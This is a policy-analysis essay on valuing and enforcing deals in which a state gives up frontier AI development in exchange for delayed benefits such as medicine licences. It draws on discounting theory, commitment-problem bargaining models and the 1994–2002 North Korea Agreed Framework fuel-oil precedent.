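| Discount rate | Where it comes from | Value of the licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Freeman and Groom, for projects that pay off in disasters | $196 million |
| 3% | Britain's new headline rate; common in global health | $155 million |
| 4% | Haacker and colleagues, upper-middle-income countries | $132 million |
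| 5% | Haacker and colleagues, low- and lower-middle-income countries (minimum) | $113 million |
| 7% | United States (higher rate) and Australia | $83 million |

A rich state would do best to start from a discount rate of about 3%, and a fast-growing poorer one from about 5%, and to account for the lapse risk separately. That values the licence at between $110 million and $160 million. The value depends heavily on the rate, but no defensible rate brings it near $800 million.

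#### Rates that fall over time

Many governments use lower discount rates for the distant future. The best-known reason comes from *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998). Nobody knows what the right rate will be a century from now, and Weitzman showed that when several rates are possible, one should average their multipliers rather than the rates. The same mathematics makes an uncertain date valuable.

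Suppose the right discount rate is either 1% or 7%, with even odds. The average rate is 4%, but averaging the multipliers is equivalent to a steady rate of 3.1% over 20 years and 1.7% over 100 years. After 100 years, the 7% multiplier is almost zero, so nearly all of the average comes from the 1% multiplier. Over still longer periods, the effective rate approaches 1%, the lowest possible rate.

The US Environmental Protection Agency asked twelve economists, including Weitzman, whether the discount rate should fall over time. Cropper, Gollier and colleagues report that the twelve agreed the theoretical case for a falling rate was compelling. Freeman and Groom also agree, but they find that the ordinary fluctuations in British consumption since 1830 are too mild and too brief to justify much of a decline, and that only the possibility of a lasting change in growth justifies a larger one. They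 would lower the British rate to 2.5% after year 30 and to 2.25% after year 75.

These falling rates do little for a licence, because its benefits end before they take effect. With even odds of 1% and 7%, the invented licence is worth $147 million, compared with $132 million at a steady 4%. The state's losses are another matter if they are permanent. A loss of $1 a year for ever has a present value of $25 at 4%, but $57 with even odds of 1% and 7%. So a state that fears it will never regain its place in AI should weigh that loss more heavily under Weitzman's argument, while the medicines gain only about a tenth. (Weitzman's simple version assumes that the decision is small compared with the world economy and unconnected to how the economy turns out. Giving up frontier AI might be neither.)

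### Leaders with short horizons

Leaders may discount the future much more steeply than their treasuries advise. One reason is *present bias*, an ordinary human tendency to give extra weight to the present. In a 1997 model by the economist David Laibson, a person values what happens now in full and marks down everything later by an extra factor, *β*, on top of normal discounting.

The model helps explain why a leader might sign an agreement and then regret it. Delaying the start may make an agreement easier to sign without making it easier to keep. If *β* is 0.7, and stopping frontier AI costs 10 at the start and brings later benefits worth 12 after normal discounting, a leader asked to start today compares a cost of 10 with a benefit of 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 and refuses. If the agreement starts next year, the cost is also in the future and shrinks to 7, which is less than 8.4, so the leader signs.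 A year later the cost is immediate and counts as 10 again, and the leader wants to get out.

The other reason is that leaders lose their jobs. If a leader cares only about benefits that arrive while still in office, a 15% chance of leaving each year has exactly the same effect as a higher discount rate. In the first case of the example, it cuts the value of the licence from $71 million to about $7 million. An American president who signed at the start of a first term would certainly have left office by year 12.

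Voters could correct this by rewarding leaders who plan ahead, but evidence suggests they don't. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage.

Surveys suggest that ordinary people are just as impatient over short periods. *Discounting money and health effects from communicable and noncommunicable diseases in Thailand* reviews earlier measurements, including one by Maureen Cropper and colleagues in which the median rate was 17% over five years but only 3.7% over a hundred. At 17%, one life saved today counts as much as 2.2 lives saved in five years, and the invented licence would be worth $18 million.

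Not all leaders behave like this. Some care about their party or their place in history, and some expect to rule for decades. A leader can also claim credit for new medicines on the day of signing, long before any patient takes one. Short horizons also make some losses matter less to a leader, since a successor may bear the loss of military and bargaining power, for instance. An impatient leader might therefore accept a deal that is bad for the country because its worst effects would come after the next election.

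### Should a state discount lives?

So far, *b* has been a sum of money, but the main benefit of a medicine is that people live longer or suffer less. Many people find it wrong to treat a life saved in twelve years as worth less than one saved today, since the person saved will value their life just as much.

Nearly all health economists accept discounting costs, but they agree less about discounting health benefits, according to *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, a guide to measuring those benefits. National guidelines mostly recommend discount rates between 1.5% and 5% for health, and some also recommend trying 0% as a check.

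The best argument for discounting lives starts with the fact that money can save lives at any date. Suppose $1 million would save 100 people this year. A health ministry could instead invest the money at 3% and save 103 next year. If later lives count in full, 103 is better than 100, so the ministry should wait. It will face the same choice every year, so it will never treat anyone. Economists call this the *Keeler–Cretin paradox*, and it arises whenever a state discounts health at a lower rate than costs.

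The paradox could matter in a negotiation, although some economists think it has little practical importance because ministries have to spend most of their budgets each year and voters wouldn't put up with endless postponement. If a restraining state discounted money at 3% and health at 1.5%, a developer state could offer it 2% more medicine for every year of delay, and the deal would look better on paper the longer the medicine was delayed.

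The Ramsey rule gives a good reason to discount health less than money. Much of the discount rate comes from the idea that an extra dollar matters less to richer people, which isn't true of an extra year of life. For this reason, HM Treasury's guidance of February 2026 dropped the growth term for health and discounted it at 1.5%, compared with 3.5% for other benefits.

Freeman and Groom accept the reasoning but would calculate the value differently. They would convert each year's health benefits into money, let the value of health rise with incomes, and then discount it like everything else. If the value of health grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 3.5%, the result is almost the same as discounting health at 1.5%. The advantage is that officials have to state how fast they think the value of health is rising, which they can check against evidence. Lomas, Claxton and Ochalek (2021),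 in *Accounting for country- and time-specific values in the economic evaluation*, make a related criticism of guidelines for poorer countries. The value people place on health and the cost of producing more of it both change as a country's economy grows, but the guidelines don't state their assumptions about either. A health ministry that expects the cost of saving a life to rise each year also has less reason to postpone treatment, which weakens the paradox.

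The remaining reason to discount a later benefit is pure impatience. The Stern Review of 2006, a British government report on climate change, concluded that discounting for impatience was not ethically defensible where a decision makes large and irreversible transfers from future generations to the present one. This objection is weaker for a licence, because most of the people whom a medicine would save in year 12 are alive now. A patient who is 80 in that year, for example, is 68 today. Impatience also makes little difference over such a short period. At 0.5% a year, it reduces the value of a benefit in year 16, the middle of the window, by about 8%.

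A state could reasonably discount the health benefits of a licence at 1.5% to 3% and the savings to its budget at its ordinary rate. A state that does not discount lives at all still has to allow for the chance that the drug fails or the promise is broken. With no discounting, an even chance that the medicine works and a 3% risk that the promise lapses, the hypothetical licence is worth $248 million. It would be worth $400 million if there were no risk of a lapse.

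## Why a promise of later benefits is hard to rely on

The 3% lapse risk in that example was a guess, held constant for twenty years. In practice, the risk would probably rise over time. When the two states sign, the restraining state can still build frontier AI, so the developer state has good reason to keep it content. By the time a medicine is ready, the restraining state may have lost that ability, and the developer state could then keep the medicine to itself at little risk.

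The trouble builds up in this order:

1. The restraining state stops. Its researchers move abroad and its data centres age.
2. Each year, it would need longer to get back to the frontier.
3. Its threat to resume, which was the developer state's reason for paying, gets weaker.
4. The developer state risks less and less by failing to deliver.

The restraining state can foresee all this before it signs, so it may refuse an agreement that would have left both states better off. This is a *commitment problem*, meaning that a deal both sides want fails because one side will later gain by breaking it. The problem can arise even if the developer state's leaders sincerely intend to share, because they can't bind whoever holds office in year 12.

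Ukraine had a version of this problem. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia annexed Crimea twenty years later. (Ukraine never had full control of the warheads, so it is unclear how much they would have protected it.)

### Bargaining while power shifts

Political scientists developed the theory to explain wars. A war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is normally a settlement that both would prefer, but they don't always reach it. In 1995 James Fearon suggested that this is sometimes because states can't trust each other to stick to the settlement. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the different cases Fearon had described share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

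Suppose one side is weak today but will soon be strong. It can try to avoid a war by promising its rival a generous share for years to come. Once it is strong it can demand more, though, so the rival should count only on the share it would still get then. If the rival could expect more by fighting now, it fights. For two patient states, war is certain in Powell's model when

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*,

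where Δ is the coming rise in one side's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that a war would destroy. If a war would destroy 20%, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

Powell also applies the argument to coups and civil wars, and it should cover any wasteful way of securing a share before the chance is gone, including a technology race. Suppose racing wastes a fifth of the prize through accidents and duplicated work. A state with a 30% chance of winning would raise its rival's chance by 30 percentage points if it stopped for good, which is more than any promise of later sharing could make up for. If its chance were only 2%, its rival would gain just two points, so an agreement would still be possible. This calculation is crude, but it suggests that the states whose restraint matters most are also the hardest to reassure.

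Sometimes the concession itself causes the shift in bargaining power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded territory from Finland, including small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both would have preferred to avoid. A state that gives up its frontier AI programme is in a similar position, because it will find the other side's next demand harder to refuse.

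### The most a developer state will pay

Some agreements hold even though nobody enforces them. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) models payments to states that could build nuclear weapons but have not. The payments continue because the recipient would start building if they stopped. *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* points out that the payer therefore has to keep paying in every period. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) names Pakistan, North Korea, Egypt, Libya, Iran and Saudi Arabia as countries that have threatened to seek nuclear weapons unless the United States met their demands.

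However, the recipient has to keep its ability to build. *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Stanford FSI, 2016), the abstract of a talk on this research, lists the expected loss of that ability as a main reason states build weapons even when a deal is available.

A short calculation shows how much the ability to return matters. Suppose the developer state gains *g* each year from the other state's restraint and pays it *x*. Let *δ* be the weight it puts on next year relative to this one (0.9 corresponds to a discount rate of about 11%). If it pays for ever, the agreement is worth

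(*g* − *x*) / (1 − *δ*).

If it stops paying, it saves *x* at once. The restraining state resumes, but needs *k* years to become a serious competitor again. The developer state therefore enjoys *g* this year and for *k* more years, and nothing after that, which is worth

*g* × (1 − *δ*<sup>*k*+1</sup>) / (1 − *δ*).

Paying is at least as good as defaulting only when

*x* ≤ *δ*<sup>*k*+1</sup> × *g*.

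| Years the restraining state needs to return (*k*) | Largest payment that enforces itself, with *δ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90*g* |
| 5 | 0.53*g* |
| 10 | 0.31*g* |
| 20 | 0.11*g* |

The payment also has to cover the restraining state's yearly loss. If that loss is half of *g*, the agreement can hold when the state could return to frontier AI within five years, but it fails when returning would take six.

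Licences have one advantage over cash, because the recipient may value a licence at far more than *x*, the payment's cost to the developer state. Cash costs the giver exactly what the recipient gets, whereas a licence to a dementia drug costs the patent's owner some sales in one country and could give the people there many years of better health.

The timing is a serious disadvantage. The formula assumes a payment every year. If the developer state instead pays one large sum at the end of every twelve years, it has to hand over the whole sum when it could simply keep it. With *δ* at 0.9, the largest sums it would be willing to pay are worth only 31% as much as the largest yearly payments it would be willing to make, when both are valued on the day the first yearly payment would be due. The two sets of payments are worth the same on their own first payment dates, but the large sums start eleven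 years later. By then *k* has probably grown as well, which lowers the limit further.

The agreement also can't have a known last delivery. Suppose the developer state has promised five medicines and delivered four. After the fifth, the restraining state has nothing left to wait for and may resume frontier AI development, so delivering it secures no further restraint. A purely self-interested developer state would therefore withhold the fifth medicine, and if both sides expect that, the same reasoning applies to the fourth.

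### Sharing technology so that the laggard stays close

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain much like this one, in which a leading state shares technology with a laggard that agrees not to race. The two states start with different amounts of AI knowledge. In each period, either can fund research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both. Any new discovery at the frontier might turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race and brings a lasting gain to the winner and a lasting loss to the other state. In the basic version, each state can see everything the other does.

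Under the sharing agreement, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard does any research, the agreement ends permanently and both go back to competing.

Whether the agreement holds depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one example, both states keep to it when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the laggard would rather race because it might win. If the lead is three or more, the leader stops sharing because it will probably win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary AI advances are moderately valuable and the final breakthrough matters a great deal. If ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up racing, sometimes without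 getting anything in return. If they are worth too much, both states race however far apart they are.

Higher stakes can therefore make the leader more willing to share. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's yearly loss from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader would not share whatever the size of the gap, because it had less to fear from a race.

In a version of the model where the leader pays in money, the laggard gets no knowledge, so it falls further behind with each discovery, and the most the leader is willing to pay keeps falling. Eventually the leader could stop paying without setting off a race. The laggard would resume racing before that point, so the leader would stop paying even earlier, and the agreement unravels back to the first day. A single large payment in advance also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments can still work if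 discoveries come slowly, and in some cases they work where sharing technology does not. Sharing technology has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come fast but the final breakthrough is a long way off.

In this model, a licence to a medicine, like money, does not help the restraining state rebuild a frontier programme. This makes medicines attractive for the developer state to share, but it also means that sharing them does not preserve the threat of rebuilding, which gives the developer state a reason to keep providing benefits.

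The model also leaves out the years that may matter most, because the states make no moves after the final breakthrough, which the leader never shares. If the best medicines come from AI systems beyond that point, the restraining state will have no way to punish a default while it waits for them.

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the nuclear treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Many other states objected, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 could build a bomb within a decade. From the second half of 1967 the superpowers revised the draft to guarantee access to civilian nuclear technology. This fits the Goldilocks effect fairly well, since those states were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers but far enough from one to accept civilian technology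 instead. Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, disputes that the treaty was such a trade. Swango argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that joined and was willing to help some that stayed out.

Civilian nuclear technology also keeps a state's engineers in practice. According to a 2004 United Nations report, at least 40 states had the industry and science to build nuclear weapons at fairly short notice if the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty no longer constrained them. A state that receives a shipment of dementia drugs gains no comparable ability.

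### Restraint that a state can reverse

One answer is to let the restraining state retain the means to resume frontier AI development. It could keep employing its researchers and use its data centres to run permitted models. That would keep *k* small and the payments fairly safe.

It would also weaken the agreement's security purpose. If a state can return to the frontier a few months after a broken promise, it can do so just as quickly after a change of government or an unrelated dispute. The other states would have to stay ready to race, and some of the danger they were trying to avoid would remain.

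Restraint that a state can undo in a month is worth less to the developer state, so *g* is smaller when *k* is small. The formula therefore suggests a compromise, which is the longest return time at which the payments would continue and still cover the restraining state's loss. That was about five years in the earlier example. But nobody can set *k* precisely, because it depends on how fast the frontier moves and whether experienced researchers would come home.

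Letting a state keep more of its programme may also encourage it to hold out for better terms. Bas and Coe argue in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018) that deals to stop nuclear programmes are most likely either early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. They find support for this in the historical record. Late deals have to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and keep building.

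### A buyer with no reason to hurry

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer state at least wants to pay at the beginning. *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad 2013) gives a reason why it might not. Its main example is a tropical forest whose owner could profit by cutting it down, while a foreign buyer would benefit more from keeping it. The buyer already has what it wants as long as the trees are standing, whereas someone who wants a car has to buy it before driving it.

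If a forest's owner expects a buyer to pay soon for its conservation, the owner leaves the trees standing. But if the trees are safe, the buyer puts off paying, and if the buyer never pays, the owner cuts them down. Neither side can therefore stick to a fixed plan, so in Harstad's main solution each acts with some probability. Suppose cutting is worth 1 to the owner, the standing forest is worth 3 to the buyer, the price is 2, and both sides value a payoff next year at 90% of the same payoff this year. The buyer then has an 11% chance of paying in any given year, and if it doesn't pay, the owner has a 17% chance of cutting. The forest has only a 43% chance of surviving, although it is worth three times as much to the buyer standing as it is to the owner cut.

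In a similar case in the Solomon Islands, villagers agreed with the Earth Island Institute, a conservation group, to protect bottlenose dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars. According to the news report that Harstad cites, the villagers received little of the money and killed as many as 900 dolphins in retaliation.

The same circle could trap a state that holds back from frontier AI before it has a firm deal, perhaps because it worries about safety. The developer state already gets the restraint for free, so the other state has to look as if it might build after all in order to be paid. Harstad's forest owner gains by making cutting more profitable but gains nothing by making the forest more valuable to the buyer. The same perverse incentive could lead a middle power to start a frontier programme so that it can sell its closure.

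Renting the forest year by year doesn't remove the problem. Harstad still expects buyers to rent forests for conservation abroad and buy them at home, because a forest in another country is expensive to guard. A developer state could only pay for another state's restraint one period at a time, because it can't buy that state's future decisions.

The result assumes that the buyer can stay away from negotiations and that there is no firm deadline. If both sides firmly expected the owner to cut the forest on a certain date unless it had been paid, the buyer would pay in time. Harstad objects that once the date had passed without payment, both would prefer to set a new one. A treaty could do somewhat better by setting payment dates and automatically releasing the restraining state from its commitment if the developer state missed one. Resuming AI development is also less final than cutting down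 a forest, because the state can stop again.

### Testing the remedies

The two states could take turns, with each step small enough that neither loses much if the other cheats. China could halt its frontier programme without dismantling it, and go further only as the United States delivered the promised benefits. Powell describes a later model by Fearon that supports this approach. In the model, two states bargain over territory that also gives military strength, and they never fight as long as each concession shifts power only slightly. If one concession shifts power a lot, as giving up a mountain pass might, the bargaining can end in war. An AI agreement would therefore have to avoid any single step that gave away most of a country's capacity, such as closing its only large data centre.

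Small steps don't guarantee a fair outcome, though. In Fearon's model, one side repeatedly asks for a little more, always leaving the other just willing to accept. Taking turns also requires the developer state to have something to hand over each time, but the new medicines won't be ready for the first ten years or so.

Escrow works even when the restraining state has become weak. The developer state deposits a sum *F* with a neutral third party and loses it if it defaults. If it keeps the interest while it complies, the largest payment that enforces itself rises to

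*δ*<sup>*k*+1</sup> × *g* + (1 − *δ*) × *F*.

With *δ* at 0.9, every $10 in escrow supports another $1 a year. For a state that would need 20 years to return, raising the limit from 0.11*g* to 0.5*g* takes a deposit of 3.9*g*, or nearly four years of the developer state's entire gain from the agreement. That is a lot of money, but perhaps not impossible. The harder part is finding a custodian whom the developer state can't pressure and whom both sides trust to decide what counts as a default. The deposit also has to be money or another existing asset, because nobody can put an undiscovered medicine in escrow.

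As a remedy, the restraining state could let local firms copy a medicine already on sale without the patent owner's consent. Its own courts enforce patents on its territory, and World Trade Organization rules allow such copying under certain conditions. This might be enough for a simple pill, but a complex biological drug also takes manufacturing know-how, and nobody can copy a discovery that a laboratory keeps secret.

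Outside inspectors can establish whether each side is keeping its word, but they can't make either side do so. Agreements may need inspectors less than one would expect. In Stafford and Trager's model, sharing survived in some cases when the leader couldn't see the laggard's research and, in a separate version, when the laggard couldn't see the leader's discoveries. In the second version, the leader hands over a discovery on a fixed schedule. The agreement can collapse if bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to give, because the laggard can't tell that from cheating.

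A promise of medicines is highly vulnerable to this kind of collapse. Ten compounds entering Phase I have only an even chance of producing at least one approved drug. A restraining state that had received nothing by year 12 therefore could not tell whether the compounds had failed or its partner had broken its promise, unless an inspector could read the trial results.

A developer state that breaks its promise would also be trusted less in future deals. Breaking other commitments would damage trust in the same way. If the United States abandoned its security commitments to NATO, for example, its promise to share AI discoveries would be less believable. A developer state could build a record by making and keeping smaller promises now, but this is weak evidence that it would keep one that requires a much larger sacrifice. A ratified treaty makes it harder for the next government to back out,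 though a determined government still could.

The formula also shows how much the right to withdraw is worth. A state that could compete again four months after leaving could rely on payments of up to 87% of *g*, compared with at most 62% for a state in Germany's position, three and a half years from opening a new data centre.

All these remedies assume that breaking its promises would still hurt the developer state. Very advanced AI could give that state new weapons, enormous wealth and protection against nuclear attack. The state could then break its promises without consequences, whatever it had signed or deposited. A rival that expects this may refuse any deal that offers only benefits, however generous, and ask instead for a share of control, such as a veto over how the most powerful systems are used or its own copies of them. Copies would be harder to take back than a promise, but they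 would also spread the technology that the agreement was supposed to contain.

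## Fuel oil for North Korea while its promised reactors were built, 1994 to 2002

The closest precedent for compensating a state while it waits is an agreement that the United States and North Korea signed in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea froze its nuclear programme within a month. In return, it expected two nuclear power reactors about nine years later and shipments of fuel oil in the meantime. The oil came for eight years, usually late, but the reactors were never delivered.

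North Korea had a working 5-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon and was building two larger ones, of 50 and 200 megawatts. All three were designed to use graphite and natural uranium, which the country could mine, and their spent fuel would be a good source of plutonium for bombs. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. The Geneva agreement ended the crisis that followed.

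### What each side promised

["The World and Japan" Database's *Agreed Framework* (1994)](#) 

gives the full text of the deal, which people call the Agreed Framework. The United States undertook to arrange for light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts by a "target date" of 2003. Reactors of this kind run on enriched uranium, which North Korea would have had to get from abroad. The United States would also make up for the energy lost through the freeze by arranging deliveries of heavy fuel oil, the thick residue left after refining crude. According to "The World and Japan" Database, deliveries had to begin within three months and rise to 500,000 tons a year. The two governments later set the first year's amount at 150,000 tons, as GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), an audit for the US Congress, records.

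In March 1995 the United States, Japan and South Korea founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to build the reactors and buy the oil. The exchange had a set order:

1. North Korea freezes its reactors and its plutonium plant, with international inspectors watching, and the oil starts.
2. KEDO builds a "significant portion" of the new reactors, but delivers no key nuclear parts.
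3. North Korea lets the inspectors establish how much nuclear material it has ever made.
4. KEDO delivers the key parts, and North Korea's old spent fuel leaves the country.
5. The first reactor is finished and the oil stops. North Korea dismantles its old facilities by the time the second is finished.

Step 3 mattered because the CIA believed that North Korea had not accounted for one or two bombs' worth of plutonium. Under the Framework, North Korea could keep that secret for years, which preserved some of its bargaining power, while KEDO held back parts that the new reactors could not run without.

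But the inspectors needed three to four years for the job, according to *KEDO Pours Concrete for North Korean Nuclear Reactor* (Kerr, 2002). Washington wanted them to start early so that construction would not have to stop. In August 2002 a Japanese newspaper reported that North Korea would not let them begin for at least three more years. On that timetable they would have finished in 2008 or 2009, and KEDO could have delivered the key parts only after that.

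### Late oil, but nearly all of it

The Framework committed the United States to arrange the oil without settling who would pay. Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress in 1995 that he expected the United States to pay $20 million to $30 million a year and other countries to cover the rest. American diplomats approached 37 countries, with disappointing results. By July 1998, KEDO was about $40 million in debt and had delivered only 152,000 of that year's 500,000 tons, with three months left, according to testimony in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998).

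Each delivery year ended in October. The figures below come from GAO through 1998 and from KEDO for 2000 and 2001. 1999 is omitted because GAO's count stops in July of that year, at 247,000 tons.

| Delivery year | Tons | Cost | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 150,000 | $16 million | October 1995 |
| 1996 | 500,000 | $67 million | October 1996 |
| 1997 | 500,000 | $65 million | January 1998 |
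| 1998 | 500,000 | $49 million | February 1999 |
| 2000 | 500,000 | $79 million (calendar year) | February 2001 |
| 2001 | 500,000 | $92 million (calendar year) | February 2002 |

By the end of 2001 KEDO had delivered 3.10 million tons of fuel oil, only about 46,000 tons less than it owed, but deliveries were too irregular for North Korea to plan around. In some months no tanker came, while in October 1996 more than 100,000 tons arrived at ports that could not unload it quickly. KEDO first gave North Korea a provisional schedule in February 1999, and even that depended on foreign legislatures approving the money.

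The price of oil was another problem, because KEDO had promised a set quantity of oil but its members gave fixed sums of money. A ton cost $104 in early 1999 and $162 in 2001. Governments gave $72 million for oil in 2001. The United States supplied $70 million of that, more than twice Christopher's upper estimate.

In May 1998 North Korea's foreign ministry responded to the shortfalls by warning of "unpredictably serious" consequences if Washington repeated "empty words", and technicians began maintenance at the frozen plutonium plant. Rust Deming of the State Department told the senators that the maintenance did not break the agreement, since inspectors were supervising it, and that the freeze was holding.

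That August North Korea test-fired a long-range missile. Congress cut the $35 million budgeted for oil, then restored it in October with new conditions, according to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*. One was progress on curbing North Korea's missiles, which the Framework had not mentioned.

### Reactors at least five years behind

Reactor construction went much more slowly than the oil deliveries. KEDO broke ground at Kumho, on the east coast, in August 1997, but its members didn't agree on how to divide the cost until November 1998. South Korea would pay 70% and Japan $1 billion. KEDO signed the main construction contract with the Korea Electric Power Corporation on 15 December 1999, more than five years after the Framework. KEDO's *Light Water Reactor Project* gives the contract's base value as $4.182 billion, and NTI puts the whole project's budget at about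 $4.6 billion.

The site had almost no infrastructure, so the contractor built roads, housing, a power supply and a harbour. It also levelled a hill 60 metres high. North Korea caused some of the delays. Japan froze its funding for a time after North Korea's missile test. In April 2000, during a dispute over contract terms, North Korea withdrew about half of its 185 workers, and the contractor eventually brought in about 430 workers from Uzbekistan. The original turbine supplier also refused to take part, so KEDO had to find another.

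North Korea's nuclear regulator issued a construction permit in September 2001, and workers poured the first concrete for the reactor buildings on 7 August 2002. Kerr reported at the time that the first reactor would not be ready before 2008, at least five years after the target date.

### The wrong fuel for North Korea's power plants

Planners based the amount of oil, 500,000 tons a year, on what the oil-fired power station at Sonbong, near the Russian border, would burn at full capacity. The plant actually ran at about 40% of capacity, which KEDO's contractor considered normal for a North Korean plant of its age.

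Few other plants could use much of the oil. In *DPRK Energy Sector*, Von Hippel and Hayes (1997) counted 62 major power plants on the national grid: 42 were hydroelectric, 18 ran mainly on coal, and two ran on oil. Sonbong, at 200 megawatts, was by far the larger of the two oil plants. The two governments agreed to let other plants use KEDO's oil, but most of these were coal plants that burned a little oil alongside poor coal. Von Hippel and Hayes estimated that about 150,000 tons of North Korea's heavy fuel oil went into storage in 1996, equal to nearly a third of what KEDO delivered.

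North Korea kept some of the oil in open pits. In 2001 it burned about 453,000 tons while KEDO delivered 560,000. At the end of that year it had about 296,000 tons in storage, just below the capacity it reported.

North Korea badly lacked fuel for vehicles, and part of its fishing fleet reportedly lay idle for want of diesel. Heavy fuel oil yields very little petrol or diesel, so it was poorly suited to relieving this shortage. American officials saw the low yield as an advantage because the army would find the oil hard to use.

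The oil was still useful to North Korea. It met about 45% of the country's need for heavy fuel oil in 1996, according to a KEDO consultant. If the Sonbong power plant had burned all 500,000 tons at full capacity, it would have generated about 7% of North Korea's electricity that year. That is 40 times as much as the frozen 5-megawatt reactor could have supplied, so the oil was mostly compensation for the two reactors North Korea had not finished.

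KEDO put meters on the pipes at each plant to check that the oil was used for heating and electricity, but it could not track oil in storage or on trains. When the meters at Sonbong failed from January to April 1999, reported consumption there rose by 62%, then fell back once the meters worked again. North Korea blamed the rise on a shortage of hydropower and a leaking pit. The State Department thought perhaps 5% of all the oil had gone to unauthorised uses, which is not much for a country so closed to outsiders.

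The reactors suited North Korea even less than the oil did. Engineers avoid letting one generating unit supply more than about 10% to 20% of a grid, because the whole system may fail if that unit stops. Each new reactor would have been about 12% of an 8,000-megawatt grid, but North Korea's grid often operated as several separate pieces, and much of its capacity didn't work. *DPRK Energy 2000* estimates that only about 800 megawatts of the country's coal and oil plants were operable in 2000. The grid would have needed rebuilding before the reactors could run safely, and KEDO had not promised to do it.

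### How the deal ended

In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. Enrichment is a second route to a bomb and needs no reactor. On 14 November KEDO's board suspended the oil shipments, starting with December's. The board said shipments would resume only if North Korea took "concrete and credible actions" to dismantle the programme (KEDO, 2002). A tanker carrying 47,000 tons was already on its way, and the board let it deliver the oil, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Agree With U.S., Suspend Oil for N. Korea* (2002).

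North Korea announced on 12 December, four weeks after the board's decision, that it would restart the frozen facilities. It expelled the inspectors at the end of the month, and on 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the nuclear treaty, effective the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that its 1993 withdrawal announcement had already used up all but one day of that period.

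KEDO took longer to end the reactor project. It slowed the work in February 2003, suspended it that December and ended it on 31 May 2006. By then its members had spent $1.56 billion, most of it from South Korea. North Korea refused to return about $45 million worth of buildings and equipment at the site, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

### Cheating or slow delivery

Those who blame North Korea argue that it took oil for stopping one route to the bomb while it worked on another. KEDO's board called the enrichment programme a "clear and serious violation" of the Framework. The freeze itself covered only graphite reactors and related facilities, so it arguably allowed enrichment, but North Korea had also promised to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea in which both agreed not to have enrichment plants. According to *Agreed Framework*, an encyclopedia article,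 Joel Wit, who coordinated the Framework at the State Department until 2000, later said that Washington had known of cheating on enrichment since 1998. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a large enrichment plant, which leaves little doubt about its ambitions but doesn't establish how far it had got by 2002.

The argument that Washington failed to keep its commitments starts with the reactors, which were years late before anyone publicly accused North Korea of enriching uranium. The oil was also late in most years. Under the Framework, the United States agreed to lower barriers to trade within three months, but it did not ease its main sanctions until June 2000. It also agreed to give formal assurances against nuclear attack, but in January 2002 President George W. Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil", and a leaked Pentagon review listed it as a possible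 nuclear target.

Some officials also wanted the deal to fail. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, later called the enrichment intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework". Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* (2022) argues that the administration could have confronted North Korea and demanded that it stop enriching, and that opponents of the deal used the intelligence to abandon it instead. 38 North

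*In Deep Denial on North Korea* (2012), a review of memoirs by two White House officials, accuses Washington of being in denial about its own part in the history.

American officials thought North Korea began enriching uranium somewhere between the mid- and late 1990s, a range too wide to settle why it did so. If it began in the mid-1990s, before the reactors were seriously late, that looks like bad faith from the start. If it began around 1998, when KEDO was in debt and had no construction contract, it might have been protecting itself because it no longer believed the reactors would be built.

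Both explanations are probably right about different things. The enrichment programme was a real breach, and any American government would have had trouble sending oil once the programme became public. But stopping the oil was still a choice, and the slow delivery of the reactors had left North Korea with little to lose. By 2002 it had expected a nearly finished power station, but it had only an excavated site and some fresh concrete. Quinones (2006) blames growing mistrust between North Korea and the United States and Japan, which is fair, although both sides contributed to that mistrust.

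### What the oil bought

The frozen facilities stayed frozen for eight years. In 1998, when oil deliveries were far behind schedule, the Carnegie Endowment still judged that the Framework had achieved its most important purpose, freezing the known programme. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, estimated that North Korea could otherwise have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003. That is probably near the top of the plausible range, since it depends on North Korea finishing and running its two large reactors. Manyin (2005), in *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*, puts American energy aid through KEDO at roughly $400 million. Preventing even a small fraction of 100 weapons would have been a good return on that money.

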